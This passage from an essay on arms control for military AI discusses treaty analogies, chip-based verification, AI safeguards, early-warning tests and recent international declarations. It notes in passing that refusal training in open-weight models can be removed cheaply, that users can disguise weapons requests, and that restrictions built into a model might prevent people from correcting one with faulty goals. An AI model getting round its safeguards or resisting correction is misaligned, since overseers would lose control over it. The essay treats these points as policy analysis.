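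The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty partly supports him. Many people thought American missile-defence technology was better than Soviet technology, yet the United States accepted the same limits. Each country could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and they later reduced this to one site. The American system was unpopular at home and had survived a Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. Many officials also expected the Soviet Union to overwhelm any shield with cheaper missiles.

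In return, Washington got a freeze on the number of missile launchers on both sides, under an interim agreement signed the same day. The Soviet Union was quickly adding long-range missiles, while the United States had stopped increasing its own number. Each country therefore got limits on a competition that the other seemed likely to win. A modern equivalent might trade American limits on orbiting interceptors for Chinese limits on warheads.

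Cheap AI-designed interceptors would make such a bargain harder. In 1972 the United States gave up a shield that probably would not have worked against a full Soviet attack, but a future leading country might have to give up one that would. When the United States left the treaty in 2002, Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and Washington was more worried about missiles from states such as North Korea. Governments could probably agree most easily before they knew which of them would lead. A leading country might also accept limits later if it feared a preventive attack, the same motive Patell and Guest give for restraint.

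Verification is another obstacle. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet Union's SS-20 missile but not its SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show what an AI model will do, and methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough for experts to agree on the results.

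Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, want AI researchers to develop the missing methods with arms-control specialists. One of their proposals is to study whether limiting the computing power used for military AI would reduce particular dangers, because computing power is easier to measure than a model's abilities. They are mostly concerned with AI inside weapons and command systems. A limit would also affect weapons design, but only the work that needs a lot of computing power.

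They acknowledge several objections, including that transparency can reveal weaknesses to an enemy. They also compare military AI with biological weapons, for which governments have failed to agree on inspections despite decades of talks. In both fields, the work is spread across governments and companies, many countries can do it, and most of the technology has civilian uses. AI may be even harder to inspect because software changes quickly and leaves few physical traces.

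They reply that these difficulties make the work more urgent, and that governments should move cautiously with military AI in the meantime. That urgency is a good reason to do the research, but it does not show that a treaty would work. Governments could begin with confidence-building measures that don't require them to agree on limits, such as sharing some information about their military AI research.

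How hard a treaty is to verify also depends on what it limits. Countries can track each other's satellites in orbit, so a cap on a network of submarine-hunting satellites would be fairly easy to check, but a ban on using AI to design them would be almost impossible to check by ordinary means.

### Verification built into chips

Petrie and colleagues propose chips that could verify some promises about AI without revealing secrets. They call the technology flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned their work. Engineers would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor everything going in or out. This processor could sign a statement that, for example, a model was trained with less than an agreed amount of computing. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret key needed for signing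 and might also destroy the chip.

Governments could use these chips only to check what others had done, or they could use them to enforce rules. For example, a chip might block the training of a very large model unless several governments had approved it. No single government could change the rules on existing chips. A country able to make its own chips could replace them with unrestricted ones, but only gradually, so the others would have time to respond.

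Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish two kinds of promise that the chips might support. One is a guarantee of the balance of power, which would stop any state from getting too far ahead. For example, states could cap the computing power used in training, share their best models or give each other a veto over large training projects. They compare such a veto to a less violent form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

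A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader in AI keep its advantage but not use it to threaten others' security. The leader might promise, for example, not to develop anything that could undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It would much prefer this to a balance of power because it would keep most of the benefits of AI. Its rivals would have reason to prefer a balance of power, because if they accepted a promise that covered only the dangerous technologies people could foresee, they might be far too weak to demand a better one when an unexpected weapon appeared.

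Leaders prefer a promise not to develop new threats to nuclear deterrence, but that is harder to verify than a limit on total computing. A chip can count calculations, but it can't detect how someone will use the results. A user might look for a security flaw to repair it or to exploit it, and a simulation of water flowing around a hull could help design a research vessel or a submarine. To verify the promise, inspectors might eventually have to monitor a country's entire research system. Limiting total computing, however, would also slow medicine and other civilian research.

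Rival governments would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart a random sample, perhaps one in every thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The method would be much weaker against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model. Inspectors would therefore also have to watch the factories and keep a register of powerful chips.

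A simple mathematical model in the same research suggests that states would keep to an agreement under three conditions: a state that cheats has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, uncontrolled racing carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning is at most about one and a half times as good as keeping the balance. The third condition is the most doubtful. A government that believed that winning would bring a decisive strategic advantage might value it far more than that, or fear losing so much that it would not risk coming second.

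Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that highly secure versions could take several years to develop. Governments might start sooner with the security features of existing chips, supported by seals, cameras and inspections, but these would offer less protection against a determined state. Even a finished system would cover only AI that needs a great deal of computing, so it would be more useful for slowing a race towards superintelligence than for stopping people from using ordinary models to design missiles and drones.

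### Safeguards inside the models

AI companies can already refuse to help with weapons. After finding that people had used Claude for weapons work, Anthropic added classifiers, programs that detect and block such requests. The company expects them to be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses. Code that keeps a delivery drone steady in the wind would also steady an attack drone. A classifier strict enough to catch users who describe a weapon as something else would also block many legitimate engineers.

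Open-weight models are a larger weakness. A user who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the classifier, and can often remove its refusal training at little cost. Anthropic warns that the gap between these models and the best closed ones "should not be mistaken for safety". It wants more research on protecting open-weight models and keeps testing them to see how much safeguards on its own models can achieve.

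States can avoid the safeguards even more easily. A large state can train its own model, and a government can ask its country's companies for one with fewer restrictions. Such safeguards are therefore most useful against freelancers and armed groups, and would do little to preserve the balance between the United States and China.

In principle, governments could demand safeguards that applied to themselves. Patell and Guest consider models that would refuse to design decisive weapons for anyone. Rivals would need proof that every powerful American model had this restriction and that no secret model existed. The restriction would also have to cover ordinary research that might later produce a weapon, and the model would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the restriction. Nobody knows how to guarantee all this. A permanent restriction could also be dangerous, because people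 might be unable to correct a model with faulty goals.

### Early warning

Governments could respond sooner if they knew which weapons AI might soon make possible. Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security* describes a paper from the nuclear weapons laboratory that calls for a large American programme to study how AI can create threats, as well as work on defences. The researchers want better access to frontier models and an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where the national laboratories would use large computers to model new threats and develop defences against them.

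Their main concern is that defence planners rely on past rates of scientific progress. They note that AI has helped identify nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which might have taken more than a century at the earlier pace. They estimate that AI agents could try tens of thousands of variations on a code-making method for a few hundred dollars, while a human team might spend a year and millions of dollars on one new approach. In both examples AI produces candidates quickly, but making and testing them would still take time.

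A programme that searches for threats could also create them. To learn whether AI could design a better submarine detector, researchers might have to design one, and their government would then have a reason to build it. Foreign governments would find it hard to tell such a programme from weapons development. The Los Alamos researchers believe that studying offensive uses is the only way to anticipate what adversaries might find. That is plausible for some threats, but a government could reduce the risk by studying how to detect and counter a weapon before working on a full design.

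The tests that Anthropic plans for space and undersea warfare would be a narrower form of early warning. The company has not published any of them. One test, modeled on its drone experiments, could give a model a fixed number of attempts to find a submarine in simulated sensor data. A sudden rise in scores could give governments time to improve their decoys or begin negotiations, though it would not prove that a navy could find submarines the same way at sea.

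Someone would have to decide who saw the results. If Anthropic shared them only with the US government, they might help the US extend its lead. If it published them, other countries would learn about the dangers but also get ideas for weapons to try. Anthropic could instead publish the scores without the methods, which would give rivals a shared estimate of the danger while revealing less about how to create it.

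### What governments have agreed

The most recent international agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron presented on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies among the first signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) reports that the declaration is still open to new signatories, which may explain the additional countries.

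The signatories promise to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models, share information about serious incidents, and publish their evaluation findings, except for sensitive ones. Developers commit to having ways to shut down the models they control, including during training, and to supporting outside evaluation "where appropriate". The text mentions the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not conventional weapons or governments' use of AI in their own military research.

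Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration has little force. Stanciuc also notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when the declaration came out, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The declaration could still be useful if its members built a reliable system for testing models and sharing warnings, because they could later add tests for weapons design.

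On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, 2026). Governments have not agreed to the proposal, and a year would be very short for arms control. Countries held UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years before deciding to start drafting rules.

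The United States and China have made only limited commitments to each other. The protocol that Bessent announced in May was meant to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, so it would not restrict either government's own research. The nuclear dialogue promised in Shenzhen might be more relevant, because it could eventually cover submarine-hunting networks and missile interceptors. The two governments could discuss limits on such equipment without first agreeing on how much AI helped design it.
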